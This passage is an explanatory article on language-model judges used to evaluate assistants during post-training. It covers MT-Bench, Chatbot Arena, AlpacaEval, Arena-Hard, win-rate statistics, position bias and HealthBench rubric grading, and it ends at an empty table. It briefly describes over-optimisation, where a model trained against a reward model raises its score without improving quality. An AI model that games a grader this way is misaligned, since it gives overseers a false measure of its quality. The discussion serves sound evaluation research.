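# Language-model judges as automatic feedback in post-training research

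## What language-model judges replace in post-training research

A language-model judge is a language model that a researcher prompts to grade or compare other models' answers. Judges spread in 2023, and researchers use them mainly in post-training, the training that turns a pretrained language model into an assistant. People who build assistants repeatedly need to know whether one version answers better than another. They used to ask human raters, and human ratings remain the standard that a judge has to match.

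Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, which is not the same as answering a question well. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues gave LLaMA-13B, a pretrained model from Meta, an exam question about the Federal Reserve buying bonds, then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. All three of its examples were versions of "increasing the money supply". Vicuna-13B, which the same group had made by training LLaMA-13B further on users' conversations with ChatGPT, gave separate examples on interest rates, inflation and employment.

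Post-training usually runs in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers to prompts. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that these example answers vary in quality and capture finer human preferences poorly. Learning from human preferences therefore starts from comparisons. Annotators pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their picks, and reinforcement learning then moves the assistant towards answers with a high predicted reward. Preference optimisation uses the same pairs without a separate reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, gives direct preference optimisation, a method from 2023, as the leading example. A book with the same main title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), adds a newer kind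 of post-training, reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can verify.

### The research loop

At each stage, researchers must choose which example answers to use and how many, which algorithm to use, and how long to train. They can settle few of these choices from theory, so they experiment. They train a variant of the model with one choice changed, collect its answers to the same prompts used for every variant, and grade them against either another model's answers or written criteria. If the grade improves, they keep the change; otherwise they drop it. Then they train the next variant.

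Zheng and colleagues ran a small version of this loop on the data for Vicuna. They started from about 125,000 cleaned conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people post their exchanges with ChatGPT, and built three training sets. One contained all the conversations, and another contained only the first turn of each. They built the smallest from conversations with at least three turns written by GPT-4, which they sorted into 3,000 clusters, keeping the conversation at the centre of each. They trained LLaMA-7B on each set with the same settings, except that they used five passes instead of three for the smallest set. The longest training run took about two days on eight GPUs. GPT-4 then scored each variant's answers from 1 to 10. For comparison, they tested the variants on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many school and university subjects.

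| Model | Fine-tuning data (tokens) | MMLU (% correct) | Average score from GPT-4, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, pretrained only | none | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| Vicuna-7B, 3,000 selected conversations | 4.8 million | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-7B, first turns only | 184 million | 44.1 | 6.04 |
| Vicuna-7B, all conversations | 370 million | 47.1 | 6.00 |

GPT-4 gave nearly equal scores to the models trained on the three sets, so a researcher with a tight budget would pick the smallest set, which has about one seventy-seventh of the tokens of the largest. On MMLU, the largest set leads by ten points. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a small set of good conversations quickly teaches a model a style that GPT-4 scores highly but does little for its knowledge, and they recommended using both kinds of test. The choice of test can therefore change what a researcher tries next, even when the variants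 and training runs are the same.

### What a program can check and what it cannot

A program can score MMLU without a judge by comparing the letter the model gave with the correct one. Much of mathematics can be scored the same way. One question in MT-Bench, the question set that Zheng and colleagues built, asks for the value of 4x³ − 9x − 14 at x = 2, and the only correct answer is 0. For code, a program can run the model's solution on test inputs and check the outputs.

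Another MT-Bench question asks for an engaging travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii, which has no single correct answer. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE measure how much a text's wording overlaps with a reference text. Zheng and colleagues judged them ineffective for open questions, since two excellent posts may share little wording. The follow-up instruction is to rewrite the post so that every sentence starts with the letter A. A few lines of code can check the first letters but not whether the post is still worth reading, so a model could pass the check with nonsense.

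Judging whether an answer is helpful requires reading it, because helpfulness depends on what the user wanted, whether the answer is correct, and whether it is clear to that user at its length. Judging harmlessness also requires reading the answer. A list of forbidden words would catch a history lesson about poison gas and miss a politely worded recipe for making it, and an assistant that refused everything would pass the filter while being useless.

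For years people did this judging, and they were slow. Zheng and colleagues paid their raters $20 to judge 20 questions, which they put at about $35 an hour, so each question took a little under two minutes. At that rate, comparing one variant with one rival on 80 questions costs $80 and takes more than two hours if one person reads each question. Because raters disagree, a careful researcher wants several per question, and there are usually many variants to test. Testing twenty variants with three raters per question costs $4,800 and takes about 137 hours of reading, plus the time needed to recruit the raters and wait for them to finish. Training data has the same problem on a larger scale, and *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes large sets of good preference data as expensive and time-consuming to collect.

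A language-model judge does the reading in minutes, at any hour, but it costs money. Zheng and colleagues warned that the cost of calling a model such as GPT-4 grows with the number of evaluations. Adding three worked examples of good judgments to their prompt made each call cost four times as much.

### Three judging formats

Zheng and colleagues described three ways to set up a judge, which researchers can also combine.

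In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In their prompt, Zheng and colleagues told the judge to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, write a short explanation, and end with a letter for the winner or for a tie, which a program can extract. They also told it to ignore the answers' order and length and the assistants' names, but the judges of 2023 still showed order and length biases. In their opening example, GPT-4 used this format to compare the two replies about the Federal Reserve and preferred Vicuna's, which it called relevant and accurate. The reply was relevant, but GPT-4 missed an error in it. Vicuna had written that the central bank's bond purchases may raise mortgage and car loan rates, when they tend to lower them.

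In single-answer grading, the judge sees one answer and scores it from 1 to 10, again after a short explanation. The GPT-4 scores in the table above use this format. It scales better than pairwise comparison because it takes one pass per model, while comparing every pair among n models takes n(n − 1)/2 match-ups, which is 15 for six models and 190 for twenty. Zheng and colleagues expected that single scores might miss small differences that a side-by-side reading would reveal, and might change more than pairwise verdicts when the researcher switches judge models.

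Reference-guided grading adds a reference solution to the prompt in either of the other formats. Zheng and colleagues introduced it because GPT-4 misgraded mathematics problems that it could solve. In one example, they gave it two wrong answers to a primary-school problem about the price of ten books. GPT-4 found the correct total, $280, when asked the question on its own, but as a judge it calculated $295, the total one of the two assistants had given, and declared that assistant correct. On ten mathematics questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 in 2023 accepted a wrong answer as right in 14 of 20 cases. Telling it to solve the problem before grading cut that to 6, but it sometimes copied the wrong answers, which were still in the prompt. The best results, with 3 failures in 20, came from having GPT-4 solve the problem in a separate call, without seeing the answers,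 and then adding its solution to the judging prompt as the reference. The test was tiny and models have since become far better at mathematics, so the rates are out of date, but it shows that a model can misgrade a problem it is able to solve when the prompt contains a persuasive wrong answer.

### Judges, reward models, and two uses of a grade

A judge is easy to confuse with the reward model from post-training, since both take an answer and return an opinion of it. They come about differently. A reward model learns its opinion from human choices. In the usual set-up, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, it assigns a number r to each answer, and the probability that an annotator prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

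exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

If the reward model gives two responses equal scores, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the first is one half. If the first scores 1 point higher, the probability is about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The reward model outputs only a number, without reasons, and a researcher who wants different criteria has to collect new choices and train again.

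A judge in the sense used here needs no training of its own. The researcher writes the criteria in ordinary language and can change them by editing the prompt, and the judge outputs a written explanation with its verdict. The distinction between judges and reward models is not sharp, though. Zheng and colleagues tried Vicuna-13B as an inexpensive judge and found that, depending on the prompt, between 22.5% and 78.8% of its replies did not follow the required format. So they trained it on 20,000 human votes to choose the first answer, the second answer, or a tie. The trained model compares two answers directly, as a judge does, but it learned from human choices, as a reward model does.

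A more important distinction is whether a grade is used for measurement or for training. In measurement, a researcher uses the grade to decide whether to keep a variant, while in training, an algorithm uses it to update the model. The same judge can do both jobs, and some researchers also use language models in place of human annotators for training, as in AlpacaFarm, a simulator from 2023. A grader's errors cause much more trouble in training. The reward model only approximates what people want, and an algorithm that takes thousands of small steps towards a higher reward will also find the places where the approximation is wrong. Researchers call this over-optimisation, when the score keeps rising in ways that no longer improve quality. Measurement has a milder form of the same problem, since a researcher who tries a hundred variants and keeps the ten that GPT-4 scored highest has selected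 both for quality and for whatever GPT-4 mistakes for quality.

### Two human yardsticks

Zheng and colleagues tested whether language-model judges could replace people by comparing the judges' verdicts with human verdicts, which they collected in two ways.

MT-Bench is a controlled test with 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and the humanities with social science. Each question has two turns, and the second builds on the first. Six models answered all the questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. The raters were 58 people, mostly graduate students from more than ten universities, whom Zheng and colleagues counted as experts. Each rater compared pairs of anonymous answers to at least 20 questions, voting once after each turn. Their instructions were nearly the same as GPT-4's,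 and for some questions, such as those in mathematics, they could look at a reference solution. They cast about 3,000 votes. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time.

Chatbot Arena collects many votes on varied questions, with little control over the questions or the voters. An unpaid visitor types any question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before seeing the models' names. The site gathered about 30,000 votes in its first month in 2023, and Zheng and colleagues used 3,000 of them, from 2,114 internet addresses, for their comparison with language-model judges. The questions reflect what visitors happened to want to ask, and nobody knows whether voters checked the facts before choosing.

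The site has since become a company called Arena, which claims more than 5 million monthly users. On November 22, 2026, its text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). The voting procedure is largely the same, and only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking (Arena, *FAQ*). Developers now also use Arena in their research, testing unreleased models there under codenames, often many variants of one model. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the company shares some of the feedback with them.

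Arena turns its votes into ratings with the same Bradley–Terry formula that reward models use, but it rates whole models instead of single answers. In the November ranking, the top model led the next by seven points. If Arena's points follow the usual chess rating scale, the top model should win about 51 of every 100 votes between the two. Distinguishing that gap from chance takes on the order of 10,000 votes for that one pair, far more than a researcher can gather for each variant in the loop.

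## Win rates from pairwise comparison, and the effect of answer order

A researcher who trains a new variant every few days cannot gather 10,000 votes on each one. Instead, a judge can compare the variant's answers with those of a baseline model that stays the same throughout the project. The researcher summarizes the verdicts as one percentage, the win rate.

### What a win rate measures

The variant earns 1 for each prompt on which the judge prefers its answer, 0 when the judge prefers the baseline's, and ½ for a tie. The win rate is the average of these values:

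win rate = 100% × (wins + ½ × ties) / prompts

If the variant wins on 400 of 805 prompts, ties on 30 and loses on 375, its win rate is 415/805, or 51.6%. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, give a more general version:

win rate(m, b) = 100 × E[f(z_m, z_b, x)]

In this formula, x is a prompt, z_m and z_b are the answers of the model and the baseline, f is the judge's verdict, and E is the average over prompts. The verdict can be any number from 0 to 1, so if the judge gives a 70% probability that the model's answer is better, the comparison adds 0.7 to the sum instead of 1.

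A win rate is easy to interpret because a model scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns a win rate of w into 100% − w. The variant's 51.6% therefore corresponds to 48.4% for the baseline, and any score above 50% means the judge prefers the variant more often than not. Both properties require the judge to give the same verdict whichever answer it reads first, but real judges often change their verdict when the order changes.

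A win rate measures how often a variant wins but not by how much. A variant that is slightly better on 60% of prompts and much worse on the other 40% has a 60% win rate.

### AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

AlpacaEval began in 2023 as a development tool for Alpaca, an instruction-following model from Stanford University. It has 805 instructions, which its developers chose to resemble what people typed into Alpaca's public demo. A model answers all of them, and a judge compares each answer with one from a baseline model, seeing the two in random order. The original baseline was text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the original judge was GPT-4. By 2024 GPT-4 Turbo was both the baseline and the judge.

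AlpacaEval has ten times as many questions as MT-Bench but no follow-up turns, and it compares each model with only one opponent. Adding a variant to the leaderboard takes 805 comparisons, no matter how many models are on it. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, 1,000 comparisons by GPT-4 in 2023 cost $13.60 and took about 24 minutes, while the same number by crowd workers cost $300 and took about ten hours. A full run cost about $11 with GPT-4 and about $240 with crowd workers. The documentation recommends the benchmark for quick checks during development and advises against relying on it for decisions such as whether to release a model.

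Arena-Hard came a year later and mainly changed the prompts. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) started from 200,000 prompts that visitors had typed into Chatbot Arena. They removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English prompts, and sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then counted how many of seven qualities each prompt had, including specificity, complexity and a need for technical accuracy. They removed prompts with fewer than six qualities and topics with an average below five, then drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics, for a total of 500.

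Li and colleagues filtered prompts by quality score because easy prompts make differences between models hard to see. When two models both answer "hi" acceptably, the judge's verdict is nearly random. To check this, they sampled 50 prompts at each quality score and compared pairs of models on them, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The stronger model's lead grew as the score rose.

The judging differs too. The judge first writes its own answer to the prompt, then picks one of five labels, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", so a bad loss lowers a model's score more than a narrow one. It judges every pair in both orders, for a total of 1,000 judgments per model. Li and colleagues fit the Bradley–Terry formula to all the comparisons and convert each model's rating back into a win rate against the baseline, a GPT-4 version from March 2023. Unlike an ordinary win rate, this one also reflects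 the strength of the verdicts.

### Sampling error

The 805 prompts are a sample of everything users might ask, and another 805 would give a somewhat different win rate. The standard error measures how much the result would typically vary between such samples. For a true win rate p and n prompts without ties, it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n).

For a win rate of p = 0.5 over n = 805 comparisons, the standard error is 0.0176, or about 1.8 percentage points. With GPT-4 as judge in 2023, AlpacaEval reported standard errors of 1.8 points for a model with a 45.7% win rate and 0.7 points for one with 95.3%. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the observed value, so an observed 52% is compatible with a true win rate from roughly 48.5% to 55.5%. The variant may therefore be better than the baseline or slightly worse.

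Comparing two variants adds a second source of error. Suppose variant A scores 51% and variant B 53% against the same baseline. Their errors are partly correlated because both variants answered the same prompts. If they get the same verdict on 70% of prompts, the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points, compared with about 2.5 if the errors were independent. B's lead is then only about one standard error, and making it two would take roughly 3,000 prompts.

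The error is a bigger problem when a researcher keeps the best of many variants. If twenty variants were exactly as good as the baseline and their errors were independent, the highest of the twenty win rates would average about 53.3%. Shared prompts reduce this effect in practice, but the winning variant's score still tends to be too high. The simplest check is a second run on fresh prompts.

Running the same judge again on the same prompts and answers measures only the judge's own randomness, not the error that comes from the choice of prompts and answers. In *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, a blog post on the first version of Arena-Hard, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo judge one set of GPT-3.5 Turbo answers three times and got win rates of 23.05%, 22.93% and 22.75%, though the 95% interval for that model extended about two percentage points on each side.

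Li and colleagues measure a benchmark's precision by its separability, the percentage of model pairs whose 95% intervals do not overlap. Among the 190 pairs formed by twenty models, MT-Bench separated 22.6%, AlpacaEval with its length-controlled win rate 83.2%, and Arena-Hard, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 87.4%. The models ranged from Vicuna-33B at 8.6% to a new GPT-4 Turbo at 82.6%, so most pairs were far apart. Variants from one project usually score much closer together. On the same leaderboard, eight models scored between 22.8% and 24.8%, each with an interval of about ±2 points, and Arena-Hard could not rank them.

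### The baseline and the judge

A win rate can be interpreted only relative to its baseline. On AlpacaEval in 2023, with text-davinci-003 as the baseline and GPT-4 as the judge, GPT-4 scored 95.3% and Alpaca-7B 26.5%. With GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge, Dubois and colleagues report 23.6% for GPT-4 and 2.6% for Alpaca-7B. Because the judge also changed, the drop does not isolate the baseline's effect, but most of it must come from the much stronger baseline. The gap between the two models also shrank, from 69 percentage points to 21.

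A baseline that is far stronger or weaker than the variants makes improvements hard to detect. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an improvement that raises a variant's win rate from 50% to 55% against an equal baseline would raise it from 95% to only 95.9% against a much weaker one. The standard error is smaller near the extremes, but not by enough to make up for the smaller gain. On 805 prompts, the first gain is about 2.8 standard errors and the second about 1.1. To detect a small improvement equally clearly, the researcher needs roughly five times as many prompts with the weak baseline as with the equal one.

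Comparing two variants directly is more precise than comparing their scores against a third model, because the result has one standard error instead of two. It also avoids misleading rankings, since a variant can raise its score by getting better at whatever the baseline does badly and still lose to the other variant. However, direct comparison takes more match-ups when there are many models, which is why leaderboards use a fixed opponent.

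Changing the judge can change how models rank. In 2024, Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus as the judge on Arena-Hard and kept the same baseline. The win rate of Yi-34B-Chat, an open model, rose from 23.1% to 46.6%. GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 24.8% to 34.7% while a June 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 37.9% to 30.6%, reversing their order. This was partly because Claude 3 Opus rarely called an answer much worse and treated errors in code and mathematics as minor, while GPT-4 Turbo penalized them heavily. Win rates are therefore comparable only if they share prompts, baseline, judge and judging prompt.

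### Position bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of its position in the prompt. To test for it on MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 first-turn questions twice, producing pairs of nearly equal quality, and showed each pair to the judge in both orders. A judge without position bias should reach the same conclusion both times. GPT-4 did so in 65.0% of cases, favoured whichever answer came first in 30.0%, and favoured whichever came second in 5.0%.

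The other two judges did worse. GPT-3.5 was consistent in 46.2% of cases and favoured the first answer in 50.0%, while Claude-v1 was consistent in only 23.8% and favoured the first in 75.0%. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the two assistants in the prompt, GPT-4's results barely changed, but Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56.2% and it favoured the second answer instead. Much of Claude-v1's apparent preference for the first position had been a preference for the name "Assistant A".

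These percentages imply an error in the win rate when the answer order is fixed. Suppose a variant is exactly as good as the baseline and its answer always comes first. It wins half of the 65.0% of prompts with a consistent verdict, which is 32.5% of all prompts. It also wins the 30.0% on which GPT-4 favours the first answer, and loses the 5.0% on which GPT-4 favours the second. Its win rate is therefore 62.5% instead of 50%. This 12.5-point error is seven times the standard error on 805 prompts, so the variant would look like a large and certain improvement. If its answer always came second, its win rate would be 37.5%. Adding prompts would narrow the confidence interval in both cases but would not correct the error.

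The test was deliberately hard, since even people could not always tell the two answers apart, and Zheng and colleagues saw less position bias in some other comparisons. The judges always called identical answers a tie, but small differences were enough to make the order matter. Variants of one model often differ in similarly small ways, so the test is more like a researcher's direct comparison of two variants than a comparison with an unrelated baseline.

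### Fifteen judges and three measures

If a judge's verdict changes when the two answers are swapped, the cause could be position bias or random answering. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tried to distinguish these causes with three measures, using more than 150,000 judgments from 15 judges in the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. On MT-Bench, the judges compared answers from 30 models with answers from Vicuna-13B. On DevBench, a set of software development tasks, they compared answers from ten models with answers written by people.

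Repetition stability is the share of repeated trials on the same prompt in which the judge gives its most common verdict. Shi and colleagues used three trials, so verdicts of A, A and B score two thirds. A judge that flipped a coin would average 0.75 over three trials, so only scores well above that indicate a stable judge. GPT-4 scored 0.97 on MT-Bench.

Zheng and colleagues measured position consistency, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same winner after the order of the two answers is swapped.

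Preference fairness shows which position the judge favors when swapping the answers changes its verdict. It runs from −1, where the judge always picks the first answer, to +1, where it always picks the second, with 0 meaning that neither position has an advantage. For a pair of answers, the published formula simplifies to the share of pairs on which the judge picks the second position both times, minus the share on which it picks the first both times. GPT-4's result in the test by Zheng and colleagues would be 0.05 − 0.30 = −0.25. Half the size of that value is the 12.5-point error calculated above.

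| Judge (models of 2023 and 2024) | Repetition stability, MT-Bench | Position consistency, MT-Bench | Position consistency, DevBench | Preference fairness, MT-Bench | Preference fairness, DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.02 | −0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.80 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
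| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.89 | −0.05 | −0.03 |

Most of these judges give almost identical verdicts when a comparison is repeated in the same order, yet change their verdict on a fifth to a third of the pairs when the answers are swapped, so chance cannot explain the changes. Which position a judge favours is much less predictable. GPT-4 leaned slightly towards the second answer on MT-Bench and towards the first on DevBench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no order bias on MT-Bench but clearly favoured the second answer on DevBench. A bias measured on one set of tasks therefore may not carry over to another.

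A judge can also be fair on average but inconsistent on individual pairs. GPT-4's fairness of 0.02 on MT-Bench means that always putting a model first would shift that model's win rate by only about one point. Yet GPT-4 changed its verdict on 18% of the pairs when the answers were swapped. The changes went in each direction about equally often, so they cancelled in the average.

Judging three answers at once is harder than judging two. On MT-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's consistency fell from 0.82 to 0.67 when a third answer was added, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 0.70 to 0.34.

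The length of the prompt and the answers had little effect on consistency, but the quality gap had a large one. The further a model's win rate was from 50%, the more often the judge gave the same verdict after a swap. A judge should find a clear winner whatever the order, but part of this result comes from how Shi and colleagues measured the gap. They calculated win rates from the same judge's verdicts and counted each changed verdict as half a win for each model. If a judge is consistent on 60% of pairs, the other 40% add 20 points to each model's win rate, which must therefore lie between 20% and 80%. Earlier work that they cite gives better evidence because it measured the gap from separate scores for the two answers. There too, judges contradicted themselves less when the gap was larger.

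Newer judges still show the bias, at least among small and inexpensive models. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs and found contradictory verdicts in 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. A judge picking at random among first, second and tie would contradict itself in two thirds of cases, so Llama 3 8B did worse than chance. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions and GPT-4.1-mini on 17 of 29. That four-question gap could easily be chance, though the paper treats it as an important difference between the two judges.

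Another paper titled *Judging the Judges* (2026), which compares ways to reduce judge bias, tests for position bias with identical answers, where the correct verdict is a tie. Judges from 2023 passed this test but failed when the answers were only similar, so passing it is weak evidence that a judge is free of position bias.

### Two remedies, and what they leave

The usual remedies are to randomise the order or to judge every pair twice.

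For each prompt, AlpacaEval randomly chooses whether the variant's answer comes first. Across many prompts, the variant gains from the order bias about as often as it loses, so a variant as good as its opponent again has an expected score of 50%. Order still decides the verdict on some prompts, but this now adds noise instead of bias, and a researcher can reduce the noise by using more prompts. With few prompts, the variant can by chance come first much more or less than half the time. A researcher can prevent this by putting it first on exactly half of the prompts.

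Zheng and colleagues preferred to judge each pair twice, once in each order, and to count a win only if the judge picks the same answer both times. Otherwise the pair is a tie. Arena-Hard also uses both orders but counts both verdicts, so a pair with conflicting verdicts adds one win and one loss. When each verdict is simply a win or a loss, the two methods give the same win rate.

Judging each pair in both orders removes the randomness that answer order adds to the win rate, because a pair whose verdict depends on order always contributes exactly one half. With GPT-4's 65% consistency and two equal models, the standard error on 805 prompts falls from 1.8 points to about 1.4. But the second judgment doubles the judging cost, and spending the same money on single judgments of 1,610 prompts would reduce the standard error to about 1.25 points. For two models of nearly equal quality, judging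 twice is the better use of a fixed number of judgments only if the judge is consistent on fewer than half the pairs. Judging twice is still worthwhile if the prompt set is fixed or new answers are expensive to generate. The two judgments of a pair concern the same two answers, so treating them as independent would make the result look more certain than it is.

Neither method recovers the correct verdict on pairs where answer order decides the outcome. Suppose a variant is better on 60% of prompts, both where GPT-4 is consistent and where order decides. The variant wins 60% of the time on the consistent 65% of pairs and gets half the points, whatever its quality, on the other 35%. Under both methods, its measured win rate is 0.65 × 60% + 0.35 × 50% = 56.5%, so its lead over 50% shrinks from ten points to 6.5. Discarding the contradictory pairs would restore the 60% in this example, but it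 leaves fewer prompts, and the remaining ones are the easiest to judge.

Other methods try to correct the judge itself. The three worked examples that Zheng and colleagues tried in GPT-4's prompt raised its consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%, though they warned that a more consistent judge is not necessarily a more accurate one. *LLM Comparative Assessment* (2023) adjusts the judge's probabilities instead. It measures how often each position wins across all the comparisons, then replaces the probability p that the first answer is better with

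αp / (αp + 1 − p),

choosing α so that both positions win half the time. If a judge gives the first of two equal answers a probability of 62.5%, an α of 0.6 brings it back to 50%. This works only if the judge outputs probabilities, and a single α assumes that the bias is the same for every prompt. Shi and colleagues found that its direction can change from one kind of task to another, so an α estimated on general questions could make the bias worse on software tasks.

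*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) estimates position bias and the models' ratings together from the same comparisons. In the MT-Bench data it analyses, Claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first, and LLaMA-13B appeared first far more often than second, so a judge's preference for one position would have changed their ratings. The paper concludes that GPT-4 favoured the second answer, but the interval it reports, −0.253 to +0.076, includes zero, so the data do not settle whether GPT-4 had a position bias.

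All these methods remove only errors that depend on answer order. If a judge prefers an answer because it is longer, that answer wins in both positions, and the judge looks consistent.

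## Rubric scores

In rubric scoring, a researcher gives the judge a prompt, one answer and a rubric of written criteria, and the judge uses the rubric to grade the answer. Because the judge sees only one answer, position bias cannot arise and the score needs no baseline. The score depends on what the criteria cover and how strictly the judge applies them.

### From one grade to a list of criteria

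Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to grade essays and other open-ended work. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric asks for one overall grade. An analytic rubric asks for a separate score on each of several qualities, such as accuracy and clarity. An atomic rubric breaks quality into statements that are either true or false of the answer.

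Zheng and colleagues (2023) used a single overall grade from 1 to 10 for each answer. A model's MT-Bench score is the average of 160 such grades, covering two turns for each of 80 questions. Two answers that both earn an 8 tie, even if a reader would prefer one of them. Zheng and colleagues converted GPT-4's single grades into pairwise verdicts and compared them with human votes on the first turns. GPT-4 and the human voter both picked a winner in 58% of these comparisons, against 64% when GPT-4 saw the two answers side by side. The scale also leaves little room to measure improvement, since GPT-4 gave its own answers an average of 8.99 and a better model could score only about one point higher.

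An atomic criterion leaves less to the judge's discretion. If the criterion states the correct fact, the judge can check the response for that fact instead of relying on its own knowledge. The criterion then serves the same purpose as a reference solution, which cut GPT-4's failures as a judge in the MT-Bench mathematics test from 14 of 20 cases to 3.

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps to name the expected facts in a rubric. They took 490 questions from MedHallu, a dataset that pairs each medical question with a correct answer and a plausible false one. Qwen3-14B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4.1 scored both answers with three rubrics: a general rubric for all questions, broad criteria generated for each question, and detailed criteria that named the expected facts. With the general rubric, the judges differed widely in how well they separated true answers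 from false ones. The weaker judges came much closer to the strongest when they used the detailed criteria.

Farrow and colleagues measured separation as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher, counting a tie as half, so chance gives 0.5. On the hardest pairs, the detailed rubrics reached 0.792. Removing the criteria that checked specific facts lowered separation to 0.662 and raised the share of ties from 3.6% to 39%, so the correct answer won outright in about 47% of these pairs, down from about 77%. The detailed rubrics reached 0.792 under favourable conditions, because the model that wrote their criteria had access to the dataset's background information on each question.

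### How HealthBench computes a score

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses atomic criteria to grade a model's replies to the final message in 5,000 realistic health conversations. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, describing what a good reply should include and avoid, and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points.

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, used the HealthBench rubrics to grade Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. One criterion they cite gives 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections. Another takes away 8 points for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. The 3,474 overviews they graded had a median of 12 criteria each, and about 30% of the criteria described content to avoid. About 15% came from a set of 34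 consensus criteria that recur across conversations, and physicians wrote each of the others for a single conversation.

For each criterion, the grader (GPT-4.1 in OpenAI's original set-up) reads the conversation and the answer and decides whether the answer meets it. A program then computes

score = points of all criteria met / sum of the positive points.

Suppose a rubric has three criteria worth +10, +5 and −8, where meeting the negative criterion means making the mistake it describes. The maximum score is 15 points because a perfect answer meets both positive criteria and avoids the mistake. An answer that meets the first criterion but makes the mistake scores 10 − 8 = 2 of 15 points, or 13%. Without the mistake, it would score 10 of 15, or 67%.

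The points reflect clinical priorities, and one omission can outweigh everything else. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which a clinician asks about a haemophilia patient with uncontrolled bleeding and falling blood pressure. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the clinician to call for help within the first two sentences, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor, and it deducts 10 for not directing the clinician to emergency help. The answer mentioned fluids but didn't give a dose or tell the clinician to call for help, so it scored −3 of 25. With the call for help, it would have scored 17, or 68%.

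A model's score on a single conversation can be negative, and papers differ in how they handle this. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) describes the original procedure as averaging the scores of all conversations and then limiting the average to the range from 0 to 1. The pseudocode from Ravichandran and colleagues limits each conversation's score to that range before averaging. If a model scores 80% on one conversation and −53% on another, the original procedure gives 13% and the other gives 40%. Ravichandran and colleagues compare the results of their own company's medical assistant with OpenAI's published scores. If they scored the assistant as their pseudocode describes, the comparison favours their product.

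### Checking the grader against physicians

OpenAI tested GPT-4.1 as a grader on 29,511 answers that physicians had already graded against the 34 consensus criteria, with 60,896 physician grades in total. It measured agreement with macro-F1. For the verdict "met", F1 combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that physicians agreed with and the share of physicians' "met" verdicts that the grader also gave. Macro-F1 averages this with the F1 for "not met", so a grader cannot do well by always choosing the more common verdict. Random guessing scores about 0.5, and perfect agreement scores 1.

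OpenAI reported a macro-F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the test on a random sample of 3,000 answers and got 0.707, against 0.681 for physicians compared with one another. GPT-4.1 therefore agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, though physicians often disagreed. The test provides less evidence about the other 85% of criteria, which physicians wrote for individual conversations.

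Hisada and colleagues also tested newer graders on conversation-specific criteria while adapting 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan. Two physicians independently judged an answer against each criterion, and a group that included physicians settled their disagreements, producing 997 verdicts on 77 conversations. Hisada and colleagues then compared nine grader set-ups with these verdicts, and the table shows six of them on two measures. Balanced F1 is higher for better graders. Score error is the average distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the conversation scores calculated from the grader's verdicts and those calculated from the physicians'.

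| Grader (2026) | Balanced F1 | Score error |
|---|---|---|
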